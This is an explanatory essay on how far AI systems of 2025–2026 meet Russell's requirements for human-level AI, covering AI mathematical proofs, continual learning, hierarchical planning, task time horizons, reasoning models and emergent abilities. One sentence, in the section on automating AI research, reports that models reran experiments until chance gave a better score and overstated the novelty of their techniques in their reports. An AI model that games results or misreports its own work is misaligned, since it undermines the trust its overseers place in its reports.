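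None of this refutes his claim about raw data, since the networks got their concepts from text, as a student does. Getting concepts from text is just as good for building a human-level machine.

### Does the mathematics of 2026 contain new concepts?

A machine's use of inherited concepts does not show that it can form its own. Mathematics is a good place to look for evidence of this ability, because famous open problems have often been solved only after someone introduced a new idea, and because a computer can check the result.

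The most famous of these problems was the Riemann hypothesis, which the German mathematician Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859. Prime numbers, such as 7 and 13, become rarer as numbers get larger, but irregularly. *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths* (Yates, 2026) explains that Riemann found their pattern to be closely connected to what is now called the zeta function. His hypothesis says that, apart from some well-understood exceptions, all the points where this function equals zero lie on a single line. If it is true, the primes stay about as close to their average pattern as possible.

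Many people thought that a proof of the Riemann hypothesis would need a deep new insight. Zador's *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof* recalls that in March 2026 Terence Tao, one of the world's leading mathematicians, thought such a problem would probably need a new type of mathematics or a new connection between existing areas. That October, he said that it needed something beyond current AI, and guessed that people and AI together might make further progress around 2050.

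Five weeks later, on 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis. He had worked on it for months with the company's model Claude, repeatedly guiding the model with expert knowledge. McBurnett (2026) quotes him in *After the heroes* as saying that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". The proof consists of 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it a day later in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Volunteers used two independent tools to confirm that the code proves exactly the standard statement of the hypothesis, and ran the proof through several checkers written in different programming languages.

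The proof is correct, but nobody yet understands it. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician who has long promoted Lean, said "we don't even know why the theorem is true". Written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages (Torres 2026, *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*). Any judgement about the proof's ideas is therefore provisional.

The early signs point to recombination. Zador reports that mathematicians have so far found no new kind of mathematics in the proof. The number theorist Filippo Nuccio, whom Torres cites, says it draws on most of the number theory of the last fifty years. Zador also mapped the proof and four others onto 35 fields of mathematics. The steps of the Riemann proof were spread over the equivalent of 12 fields, and 29 per cent of the links between steps joined two different fields. Both figures were the highest among the five proofs. They are rough,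 because Zador is not a mathematician and a program sorted the steps partly by file name, but they agree with what mathematicians have been saying about AI proofs in general.

Zador compares Claude's approach to Deep Blue's, since every theorem follows from the axioms and the hard part is searching for a path to it. The comparison makes the achievement sound more mechanical than it was. A chess program can examine every reply to a move, but no computer could try every possible argument, so Claude must have been good at judging which ones were promising. In Russell's terms, it had excellent overhypotheses. Recombination can also be original. A connection between previously unconnected areas was one of the two things Tao had thought the problem might need.

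The backgammon example suggests a stricter test. "Doubles" is a good concept because it makes the rules shorter. A proof of 17 million lines surely contains many definitions that no person wrote, but unless some of them shorten the argument or prove useful elsewhere, they are closer to labels than to concepts such as mass. Tao distinguishes the first proof of a result from its "right" proof, which mathematicians often find only after years of digesting the first. If people or machines find a short version of the Riemann proof that depends on some new object, and that object was already in Claude's code, then a machine will have formed an important concept. Some mathematicians are hopeful, and Hector Pasten and Carlo Pagano have discussed what the proof's new ideas could make possible in number theory.

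In October 2026 an AI proved the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis that confines the zeros to a narrower strip than mathematicians could previously prove, though not to a line. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that human experts have already worked through the proof, and that one of them called its implications "staggering". Evidently an AI proof can contain ideas that people understand and want to use.

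OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, is harder to use as evidence. It shows that a fluid's speed can become infinite in a finite time when an outside force pushes the fluid. The philosophers De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, report that the announcement of the Navier–Stokes proof set off a heated dispute over how much human mathematicians and AI had each contributed. The proof is correct either way, but if people supplied the central idea, it shows how well machines can develop an idea they are given and very little about whether they can come up with one themselves.

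De Toffoli and Duede would dismiss all of this evidence, because they argue that a proof has to be something people can share, understand and gain insight from. That is a reasonable account of what mathematicians want from a proof, but it does not settle whether Claude formed new concepts. A machine could have a useful concept that nobody else had grasped yet.

### Research without a proof checker

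Models have been much less impressive at research in Epoch AI's tests. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, compared six models with the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees, and none met it. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings.

The October version of the study gives an example of the last problem. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models but allowed them too little text to work with, so 22 per cent of the runs returned no answer. Hong and colleagues report that it treated these failures as an important discovery about the models. A competent researcher would have suspected that the experiment was set up badly.

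Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, tested invention more directly. They chose a training technique that people had recently published, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. They gave two models that had not seen the paper, Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, 3,000 hours of computing each on specialised chips and told them to invent a technique that would beat a strong existing method. Fable 5's technique brought no improvement. Sol's technique achieved 15 per cent of the published technique's gain, after adjusting for how much it slowed training, and Sol seems to have copied it from earlier methods. Both models reran nearly identical experiments until chance produced a better score, and their reports overstated how new their techniques were.

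This is only one task, and a hard one. Researchers already knew that the published technique worked, and many able people given the same computing time would also have failed to match it. But the models had trouble using new knowledge as well as creating it. Even when Owen and Bye gave Fable 5 the original paper, it did not reach the paper's score.

Mathematics may suit the models better because a proof checker detects wrong steps immediately, so they can make thousands of attempts and keep only what works. An experiment in machine learning gives a noisy result after hours of computing, so a researcher needs judgement about which ideas to test and which results to believe. Most sciences are more like machine learning than mathematics in this respect. The exceptions are mainly in theoretical work. For example, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports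 that the new model solved two open problems in black hole physics.

There is strong evidence that machines can combine known concepts in ways that no person had managed, but little evidence so far that they form concepts as important as mass or the electron. Hardly any people have formed such concepts either, so human-level AI does not strictly need to. It does need the judgement that Epoch AI's employees show in their ordinary work, and the models were still behind on that in November 2026, though they were improving. The best average score in the October study was 65 per cent of what the group would expect of an employee, but Hong and colleagues had already removed one task, making basic charts, because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably at the first try.

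### Keeping what is learned

A new employee may be nearly useless in the first week and very valuable after a year. A language model in the same job normally starts every task with the weights it had on the first day, so it loses whatever it learned during the previous task.

*A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Hendrycks and colleagues, measures how serious this is. It divides general intelligence into ten abilities, each worth a tenth of the total, and one of them is storing new information from recent experience. A system might have to name a person it met yesterday, or summarise the ending of a draft novel it read the day before. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero on every part of this ability, even though two years of progress had made GPT-5 a far better model.

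Under these rules, a system with no lasting memory can still score 90 per cent. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, doubts that anyone should call such a system generally intelligent. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) combines the same ten scores in a way that penalises the weakest, much like the product in the four-part machine described earlier. This lowers GPT-5's overall score from 57 per cent to 24 per cent.

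The obvious remedy is to keep training the model as it works. But a network uses the same weights for French verbs, tax law and thousands of other things, so adjusting them to fit a new fact also disturbs what they did before. Pretraining avoids this by mixing all the subjects together, so if a change damages the model's French, training on another French text soon corrects it. A model trained only on this week's work gets no such correction and loses earlier abilities, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting.

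In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025) measured how much a model forgets when it learns new facts. After ordinary training on the new facts, its score on a test of older general knowledge fell by 89 per cent. With a popular method that trains only a small set of added weights, the score fell by 71 per cent. Their own method uses a network with many memory slots, and any piece of text activates only a few of them. It changes only the slots that the new fact uses much more than ordinary text does. With this method, the model learned as many new facts, and its score on the older knowledge fell by 11 per cent.

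Another approach lets the model generate its own training material. In *Self-Adapting Language Models*, Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025) had a model read a passage, write out its implications and then train on what it had written. Reinforcement learning rewarded the notes that led to better answers. Without access to the passage, the model answered 47 per cent of questions about it correctly, compared with 33.5 per cent after training on the passage alone. But it gradually forgot earlier passages as it learned new ones.

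The technique that Owen and Bye used in their test, which came out in January 2026, also changes a model's weights based on its experience of its own mistakes. These methods show that lasting learning is possible, but an 11 per cent loss would be far too much for a model that had to learn something every day for a year.

### Notebooks in place of memory

Developers have mostly avoided the problem by leaving the model's weights unchanged and giving it more to read. *AMA-Bench* (2026), a test of memory in agents, cites a limit of 400,000 tokens (short pieces of text), or roughly 300,000 words, on what GPT-5 models can work with at once. Agents can also save notes in files and read them later, so an agent that wrote down a customer's name yesterday can give it today without any change to the model.

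Reynolds says that systems use long contexts and external storage to "fake" persistence. "Fake" is unfair for many tasks. A person who looks up an address in a diary has not faked anything, and human-level AI only has to do the task. The zero scores in *A Definition of AGI* describe models without external storage, and they understate what a product with it can do.

Notes are a poor substitute for learning from experience when the knowledge is hard to put into words. *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*, by Dwarkesh Patel (2025), who interviews AI researchers for his podcast, illustrates this with a saxophone lesson. A student makes one attempt and is sent away at the first mistake, and the teacher then writes instructions for the next beginner. Nobody would learn to play this way, however good the instructions became. Patel thinks models are in a similar position at work, and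 he sees no obvious way to give them the ability to learn on the job as people do. If he is right, closing this gap requires a new idea.

Russell's own account of science gives the other side a good reply. He points out that later scientists had only the findings and theories that earlier ones wrote down, not their experiences. Physics accumulated for centuries through something like Patel's notes. The 17 million lines of the Riemann proof are also a written record that another model can search and build on. Developers can also train the next model on the year's notes, which is slow but puts the knowledge in its weights without requiring a new idea.

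The reply works better for a civilisation than for a person. Each physicist who read Newton also spent years doing exercises, and learned skills from them that were not in the text. Retraining could give a model those skills, but a company cannot wait for the next model every time its accounting rules change. The company would need either notes good enough to replace practice or a way to update the weights with little compute and without damaging the model.

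The methods of 2025 make it plausible that a series of improvements will be enough, since one change to where a network stores new facts cut the forgetting from 89 per cent to 11. They do not show that similar changes will remove the remaining forgetting, or that a method which works for separate facts will work for skills. Newer tests such as *LongMemEval-V2* (2026) address this harder case by testing whether memory can make an agent more like an experienced colleague. The most informative result would be a learning curve over months in one job. If an agent with good notes keeps improving for as long as a new employee does, existing methods are probably enough. If it stops improving after a few days while the employee continues to improve, Patel's case becomes much stronger.

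## Planning at many levels and directing one's own thinking

A machine that knows a great deal still has to decide what to do next and what to think about while deciding, which Russell treats as separate problems. He says that discovering abstract actions is the most important step towards human-level AI, and he also wants machines to manage their own mental activity.

### Why nobody plans in finger movements

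Russell estimates that a PhD takes about a trillion actions, counting each command from the brain to a muscle as one. Nobody could plan a PhD at that level. Even if a body had only two possible commands at each moment, there would be about 10^301 sequences of 1,000 commands, and no computer could search more than a tiny fraction of them.

A plan made of a dozen large steps, with five options for each, has about 244 million versions. If each large step breaks down into a dozen smaller ones, again with five options each, planning the twelve large steps separately means considering about three billion possibilities. Planning all 144 small steps at once would mean considering more than 10^100. As long as the steps don't interfere with each other much, dividing the plan lets the planner add the number of possibilities for each part instead of multiplying them.

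People also leave the distant parts of a plan vague. Russell gives his own plans as an example. As he wrote, his brain had the exact finger movements ready for the next few words. He also planned to have lunch, watch the World Cup final on television, and move back to Berkeley in August, but he didn't need to work out the details of the move yet.

By 2019, algorithms could make and carry out plans like this if people supplied the abstract actions and explained how each one broke down into smaller steps. The algorithms had no way to come up with the actions themselves. Russell imagines a robot that knows only that it can send electric currents to its motors. An engineer can train it to stand up by rewarding it for raising its head, but then the idea of standing came from the engineer. Russell wants the robot to discover for itself that being upright is useful because it lets the robot walk,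 shake hands and see over walls.

### A library that people had already written

Language models learned thousands of abstract actions without anyone listing them. Travel guides explain how to apply for a visa, and cookery books divide dinner into courses and courses into steps. A network that learns to predict such text learns the names of the actions, what each consists of and roughly which has to come first. Russell knew that human language contained this knowledge, but he did not expect that a machine could learn so much of it by predicting words.

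*Do As I Can, Not As I Say* (Ahn, Brohan and colleagues, 2022) describes an early test at Google that connected a language model to a real wheeled robot in an office kitchen. Engineers had already trained the robot in short skills, such as picking up a sponge. When somebody mentioned a spilled drink, the language model rated how useful each skill would be as the next step, and a second network estimated whether the robot could do it from where it stood. The robot used the skill with the best combined score. Of 101 requests, it chose a suitable series of steps for 84 per cent and completed 74 per cent.

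In that experiment the language model could only arrange actions that engineers had prepared. In *Voyager*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2023) let GPT-4 add its own. GPT-4 controlled a character in Minecraft, a video game about digging and building, by writing a short program for each new task. It stored the programs that worked and used them inside longer ones. The character found 3.3 times as many different items as earlier agents, and its progress levelled off when the researchers removed the stored programs. This is only modest evidence of discovery, since GPT-4's training data included text about Minecraft and most of the skills already had names.

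The method matters more widely because ordinary programmers also name a series of small steps and then use it as a single step. An agent that writes software therefore invents abstract actions all the time, though most are minor.

Language models got around Russell's problem, without solving it, for actions that people have already named. That is enough for a great deal of human-level work, but it doesn't help much with controlling a robot's body, because books that mention standing up hardly ever give the current each motor needs from moment to moment.

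### Robots that discover skills

Researchers began working on Russell's standing-up problem before his book came out. Eysenbach, Gupta and colleagues (2018), in *Diversity is All You Need*, trained simulated robots without giving them any task. The program assigned a robot a numbered skill, and a second network predicted the number from the robot's movements. The robot was rewarded when the prediction was right, so it had to make each skill recognisably different from the others. Some of the robots learned to walk, jump or do flips.

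A robot can also earn this reward by lying still in slightly different positions, which are easy to recognise but useless. Park, Rybkin and Levine (2023) addressed this in *METRA* by rewarding robots for reaching situations that are many steps apart. Moving between two ways of lying down takes few steps, so a robot earns more by travelling. With this method, a simulated humanoid learned to move in many directions using only camera images.

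In *Divide, Discover, Deploy*, Cathomen, Mittal and colleagues (2025) had a simulated four-legged robot discover skills, then transferred those skills to a real one. The researchers had to decide in advance which aspects of its movement the robot should vary, and they added penalties to keep it from moving dangerously. Robots can therefore discover simple movements, but people still do much of the deciding about which kinds are worth discovering.

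The most useful robots have mostly learned from people instead. In April 2025 Physical Intelligence introduced π0.5, a model that let robots tidy kitchens and bedrooms in homes they had never been in. It first chooses a step in words, such as picking up a plate, and then produces the movements. This is the hierarchy Russell described, but people had labelled the steps in the training data and demonstrated the movements by controlling robots by hand. The company's next version, in November 2025, also learned from its own successes and failures, and robots using it completed some of the hardest tasks roughly twice as fast.

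In January 2026 the robot maker Figure showed a humanoid unloading and reloading a dishwasher for about four minutes without help. Four minutes is long for a robot, but agents working on computers could already complete tasks that take people hours.

### How long a task an agent can finish

METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems, introduced the usual measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a 50 per cent success rate, where length is how long the task takes a skilled human. METR times paid professionals on a set of tasks, then gives the same tasks to an agent. It fits a curve showing how the agent's success rate falls as tasks get longer, and finds where the curve crosses 50 per cent.

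The horizon measures the difficulty of a task, not how long the agent works. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems would not count as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could do them separately. A typical long task is more like repairing a complicated program in which each repair reveals another fault, so later steps depend on what the agent learned from earlier ones.

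| Month of measurement | Model | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | About 50 minutes |
| April 2025 | o3 | About 110 minutes |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 hours 50 minutes |
| November 2026 | Best public models, on newer tasks | Up to 27 hours |

The o3 figure comes from a revised version of the paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). The Claude Opus 4.5 figure comes from AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), an interview with one of the paper's authors. The horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. By November 2026 it was doubling about every 3.6 months, as Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*.

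These rates depend partly on the choice of tasks. When METR (2026) changed its set of tasks in January, its estimate of the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89. Only 31 of the 228 tasks in the new set took people eight hours or more. In May METR warned that it could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours with those tasks, and the 27-hour figure comes from newer, harder ones. Even so, the table shows about five doublings in twenty months, far too many for a change of tasks to explain.

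In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, METR attributes the longer horizons mainly to models becoming more reliable and better at adapting to their mistakes, and also to better reasoning and tool use. Small gains in reliability matter a great deal in a long task. An agent that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time, and cannot repair an error, has an even chance of completing 69 steps, which rises to 693 steps if it gets each one right 99.9 per cent of the time.

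Russell imagined a planner that would see further ahead by thinking in larger steps. An agent can also reach a distant goal with a rough plan if it notices and corrects problems along the way. Long time horizons are therefore good evidence that agents can carry out long tasks, but weaker evidence that they can foresee how those tasks will go.

### What the time horizon leaves out

Nearly all of METR's tasks involve software, machine learning or cybersecurity. They come with clear instructions, and a program can usually score the result. The professionals know no more about the project than a new employee would, so somebody who already knew the code might finish a two-hour task much faster. METR also found that agents did considerably worse when people judged their work as a whole than when a program checked it.

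METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) reported that time horizons for operating a computer through its screen were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for coding and mathematics, but were growing at a similar rate.

The *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika and colleagues, 2025) covers a wider range of paid work. It consists of freelance projects that clients had paid professionals to do, such as animations, architectural drawings and computer games. People judged whether a client would find an agent's version at least as good as the professional's. In October 2025 the best agent managed this on 2.5 per cent of the projects. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3 per cent for Claude Fable 5.2, and about 21 per cent for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. This is a large improvement, though the best agent still failed on most projects.

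AI companies have also begun to publish figures on their own work. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026), the company had reached its goal of an automated "research intern" that can carry out well-defined tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. In a sequel two months later, OpenAI estimated that agents had completed without help 46 per cent of the two-to-four-hour research tasks they received in October, up from 23 per cent in March. The two reports are compatible, because an agent can complete some tasks that take days and still fail at many that take an afternoon. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that the agents succeeded at 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but failed at 75 per cent of those that involved writing code to run finished models.

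Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses these figures to argue that METR's measure is misleading about real work. He estimates that, at 80 per cent reliability, the horizon is 33 times as long on METR's tasks as on OpenAI's own, and 41 times as long as on Google's. His numbers imply that OpenAI's agents are 80 per cent reliable only on tasks of about 12 minutes.

The size of the gap is uncertain, because Naam estimates METR's horizons from a different index, and some of the tasks researchers gave their agents may have been impossible. But he is right to warn that a 27-hour horizon doesn't mean somebody can safely hand an agent a 27-hour job.

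His figures also suggest that task length is not the main difficulty. A three-hour task is fifteen times as long as a 12-minute one, yet the agents' success rate falls only from 80 per cent to about 46. Since they fail at a fifth of the short tasks, many failures probably come from causes such as unclear instructions or unfamiliar code, which better long-range planning would not fix.

Agents are even weaker at deciding what is worth doing. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Reinforcement learning helps less here because nobody can quickly check whether a research direction was a good choice. At OpenAI, people still set research priorities and judge which ideas to pursue.

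### Which thoughts are worth having

People choose thoughts much as they choose actions. To show this, Russell asks readers to think about a juicy hamburger or Bulgarian customs regulations. He had worked for decades on how a machine should make such choices, and published a book about it with Eric Wefald in 1991.

Thinking more about a decision is worthwhile if the expected benefit outweighs the time it takes. Suppose a driver can spend two minutes looking at a map, with a one-in-ten chance of finding a route that saves half an hour. Looking saves three minutes on average, more than the two it takes, so it is worthwhile. If a second two-minute look has only a one-in-fifty chance of finding such a route, it saves 36 seconds on average, and the driver should set off.

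When playing Go, AlphaGo considered millions or billions of possible continuations for each move and concentrated on those most likely to improve its decision. But it had only one way of thinking, which was to add a branch to a tree of possible moves and evaluate the resulting position. Russell guesses that Lee Sedol, the former champion it beat in 2016, had no more than a few thousand thoughts per move, but of many kinds. Lee could divide the board into separate battles, decide to keep a group of stones alive and work out how, or dismiss a whole class of moves because they ignored a threat.

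Russell wrote that researchers did not know how to organise such varied thinking. He was sure that a simple design like AlphaGo's could not work in the real world, where a decision may involve billions of small steps rather than a few dozen moves.

Early language models had even less control over their thinking than AlphaGo. A model does about the same amount of calculation for each piece of text it produces, so if it has to answer immediately, it does no more for a difficult proof than for two plus three. Writing out the intermediate steps lets it calculate for longer and use its earlier results. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022), Wei, Wang and colleagues got a large Google model to do this by giving it a few worked examples, and its score on school arithmetic problems rose from 18 to 57 per cent.

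### Training models to reason

OpenAI went further in September 2024 with o1, the first widely known reasoning model. In *Learning to Reason with LLMs* (2024), it reported using reinforcement learning to improve the model's chains of thought. On that year's American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a difficult competition for school pupils, o1 solved 74 per cent of the problems on its first attempt, compared with 12 per cent for GPT-4o. In programming contests, o1 did better than 89 per cent of human competitors, and GPT-4o did better than 11 per cent. OpenAI did not say exactly how it had trained o1, so these scores do not show how much of the improvement came from reinforcement learning.

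In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model and described its training method in *DeepSeek-R1*. The company gave a base model problems in mathematics and programming without showing it how to reason. The model wrote out its reasoning before each answer, and a program checked only whether the answer was right and in the required format.

Suppose the model makes 16 attempts at a problem and four are correct. Each correct attempt scores 1 and each wrong one 0, so the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation, which measures how spread out the scores are, is 0.43. The algorithm subtracts the average from each score and divides by the standard deviation. This gives each correct attempt 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training then makes the text of the correct attempts more likely and that of the wrong ones less likely. If all 16 attempts succeed or all fail, their scores are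 the same, so the model learns only from problems it solves some of the time.

This training raised the model's AIME score from 15.6 to 71 per cent. The comparison is cleaner than OpenAI's because DeepSeek tested the same model before and after training. The model's chains of thought also grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, and it often stopped to re-examine an earlier step. But its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed languages, so DeepSeek trained the final version, R1, on several thousand readable examples before the reinforcement learning. R1 scored about 80 per cent, roughly the same as the latest version of o1.

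Only some of the extra length was useful thinking. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that DeepSeek's base model sometimes re-examined its steps before any reinforcement learning. They also found that the algorithm spread the penalty for a wrong answer over its whole length, so a long wrong answer was penalized less per word than a short one. This flaw encouraged the model to ramble when it was wrong.

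Reasoning models do much of what Russell thought nobody knew how to organise. Like AlphaGo, they repeat one simple operation, in their case adding a piece of text. But text can express any kind of thought, so a model can generate text that sets a smaller goal, tries a special case, questions a result or abandons an approach. These kinds of thought came from language, much as the abstract actions had, and reinforcement learning taught the models when to use them.

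### Thinking too long or too little

DeepSeek's reward depended on whether the answer was right, regardless of how long the model had thought, so the model learned only half of what Russell wanted. Chen, Xu and colleagues (2024) measured wasted reasoning in *Do NOT Think That Much for 2+3=?*. One early reasoning model, asked for the sum of two and three, worked it out 13 times before answering. When the models they tested got a mathematics problem right, their first solution was already correct in more than 92 per cent of cases.

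Models also dropped good ideas too early. *Thoughts Are All Over the Place* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) examined wrong answers to hard problems and found that in more than 70 per cent of them, the model had started at least one line of thought that could have led to the right answer but switched to another before finishing it. When the researchers made words that signal such a switch less likely, accuracy improved without any new training.

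In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple (2025) gave reasoning models puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another. As the number of discs increased, the models thought for longer, up to a point. Beyond that point, they thought less, although they had room to continue, and failed completely.

In a reply to the study, the researcher Alex Lawsen objected that some of its other puzzles had no solution and that the models might have failed only because they had to write out every move. The Tower of Hanoi with ten discs takes at least 1,023 moves, and a model that can state the general method may reasonably omit the full list. The objection is a good answer to the claim that the models cannot reason, but it does not fully explain why they did less reasoning on harder puzzles.

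Later models match their effort to the task better. When OpenAI released GPT-5-Codex, a coding model, in September 2025, it compared the model with GPT-5 on requests from its own staff. The new model produced 94 per cent less text on the tenth of requests that needed the least work, and spent about twice as long reasoning and checking its work on the tenth that needed the most.

People still make some of these decisions for the models. Developers offer settings for how hard a model should think, and Claude Fable 5.2 achieved its Remote Labor Index score on a high setting. Udinmwen reports that some researchers at OpenAI use up to $23,000 of computing a day on coding agents. Models are worst at judging how much thought a problem needs when nobody can tell them whether their answer is right, as on the research tasks where Hong found that they relied on their first attempts.

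## Sudden skills and smooth averages

Machines took about seven years, from GPT-2 to the agents of 2026, to gain the abilities on Russell's list that they now have. Whether that progress was gradual depends on the measure. A language model's average error falls smoothly as developers scale it up, but some individual skills appear suddenly.

### What a scaling law predicts

A language model's error, or loss, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the piece of text that actually came next. A model that gave the right continuation a probability of 5 per cent has a loss of about 3, and one that gave it 100 per cent has a loss of 0. Researchers average the loss over a large amount of text that the model did not see in training.

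OpenAI's *Scaling laws for neural language models* (2020) reported that this average falls along a simple curve as models get larger:

Loss = (c / N)^α

N is the number of parameters, and c and α are constants that researchers estimate from models they have already trained. Similar formulas hold for the amount of data and computing power. Some of the trends continued over a range of more than ten million to one.

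*The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) reports an α of 0.083 for Pythia, a family of openly available models, though the largest of the seven models tested did not fit the curve. With that α, ten times as many parameters multiply the loss by 10^−0.083, or about 0.83. A loss of 3 falls to 2.48, so the probability the model typically gives to the right continuation rises from 5 per cent to about 8. Another factor of ten raises it to about 13 per cent. Halving the loss would take roughly 4,200 times as many parameters.

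A scaling law lets developers estimate a model's average error, or loss, before they build it, but they cannot use it to work out whether a model with a loss of 2.48 can add three-digit numbers. Rare skills also barely affect the average. Suppose one piece of text in 100,000 depends on a difficult step of reasoning, and the probability a model gives to the right continuation there rises from 5 to 90 per cent overnight. The average loss falls by about 0.00003, too little to notice on a chart.

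### Abilities that smaller models lacked

An emergent ability is a skill that seems absent in smaller models and appears suddenly in larger ones. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) collected dozens of examples. On a test of simple arithmetic, versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero until they reached 13 billion parameters, when the score jumped. On MMLU, a set of exams in 57 subjects such as history and law, models with about 10 billion parameters or fewer did no better than guessing, while models with 70 to 280 billion scored much higher.

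Scaling up an existing method was enough to produce one skill that researchers had suspected needed a different one. GPT-3 did no better than chance at judging whether a word had the same meaning in two sentences. Its developers thought the network's design or training objective might be at fault, and suggested building a model of similar size that read text in both directions. Google instead scaled up PaLM, a model of the same basic kind as GPT-3, from 62 billion to 540 billion parameters, and the larger model beat chance.

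Some methods also worked only on large models. Wei and colleagues report that asking a model to write out its reasoning beat asking for the answer directly only once models reached around 100 billion parameters. Anyone who tried it on a small model would have had good reason to drop it.

Wei and colleagues concluded that nobody could have predicted such abilities by extrapolating from smaller models. If they were right, scaling could produce a sudden jump without the conceptual breakthrough that Bostrom and Russell had in mind.

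### How harsh scoring creates a jump

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, replied that most of the jumps came from the way researchers scored the answers. Suppose an answer is 20 tokens long and earns a mark only if every token is right. If mistakes are independent, the chance of a perfect answer is the accuracy per token raised to the power of 20:

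| Accuracy per token | Chance that the whole answer is right | Average number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 1% | 4 |
| 0.90 | 12% | 2 |
| 0.95 | 36% | 1 |
| 0.99 | 82% | 0.2 |

The model makes fewer and fewer mistakes, but its score stays near zero for a long time and then rises sharply. A short test exaggerates the jump. With 50 such questions, a model that gets 80 per cent of tokens right has a slightly better than even chance of scoring zero and looking completely unable to do the task.

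Multiple-choice tests can have the same effect. A model might raise the probability of the correct option from 10 to 20 to 30 per cent and still get no credit, because another option has 35 per cent. With a little more training, the correct option becomes the most probable, and the model suddenly gets the question right.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested this explanation. They found that over 92 per cent of the emergent abilities claimed on BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, involved one of these two kinds of scoring. When they counted the wrong tokens in GPT-3's arithmetic instead, performance improved smoothly with model size. Using more test questions showed that even the smallest model did better than chance. They also produced an "emergent" ability in networks that recognise handwritten digits by giving credit only when a network identified every digit in a set.

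Wei and colleagues had already warned that all-or-nothing scoring could hide gradual improvement. They considered this an incomplete explanation, partly because some jumps occurred on multiple-choice tests. The multiple-choice argument rebuts much of that objection. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes the suddenness as contested.

A jump in ability can matter even when a finer score shows steady improvement. A program with one wrong line may not run at all, and a client who ordered a working program has no use for one that is 95 per cent right. One wrong step can also ruin a long task, which is why small gains in reliability let agents finish much longer tasks. The jump in usefulness was real, but Schaeffer and colleagues showed that someone with the right measure could often have seen the ability coming.

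Stanford HAI's article about the work of Schaeffer and colleagues, *AI's Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage*, has a section headed "Artificial General Intelligence Will Be Foreseeable". The results do not support that much confidence. To foresee an ability, a forecaster has to know which task will matter, have a score that gives partial credit, and know how high the score must be before the ability is useful. Nobody has such a score for choosing a good research project. Schaeffer and colleagues are more careful than the article and write that their paper does not show that language models *cannot* have emergent abilities.

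### The luck of the random seed

Researchers usually train only one model of each size because training is expensive. For *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2026, first released in 2025), Zhao, Qin and colleagues trained hundreds of small models to find out how much luck matters. Models of the same size differed only in their random seed, a number that determines the network's starting weights and the order of its training examples.

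In one experiment, Zhao and colleagues trained 200 models of each size to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes the models split into two groups, one that could handle the longer numbers and one that mostly failed, with few in between. As the models got larger, the share that succeeded mostly rose gradually.

An invented example shows how this can look like a jump. Suppose a model's chance of learning a skill is 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 per cent at five increasing sizes. A laboratory that trains one model of each size might get three failures followed by two successes, and conclude that the skill needs the fourth size. Another might get one failure followed by four successes, and put the threshold at the second. Each laboratory has a 57 per cent chance of seeing a single clean jump from failure to success, even though the chance of learning the skill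 rises by the same amount at each step.

Zhao and colleagues also measured the loss on the worst token in each answer, a measure that can change smoothly, and still found two groups. Harsh scoring therefore did not cause the split, and skills can be all-or-nothing even under finer scoring.

An experiment on English grammar suggests why. The models had to turn "My unicorn does move" into "Does my unicorn move?". Two rules fitted their training questions. The correct rule depends on the sentence's structure, and the wrong one depends only on word order. On new sentences where the rules gave different answers, a model that consistently followed one rule would score either 100 per cent or zero. Most of the larger models scored 100 per cent and some scored zero.

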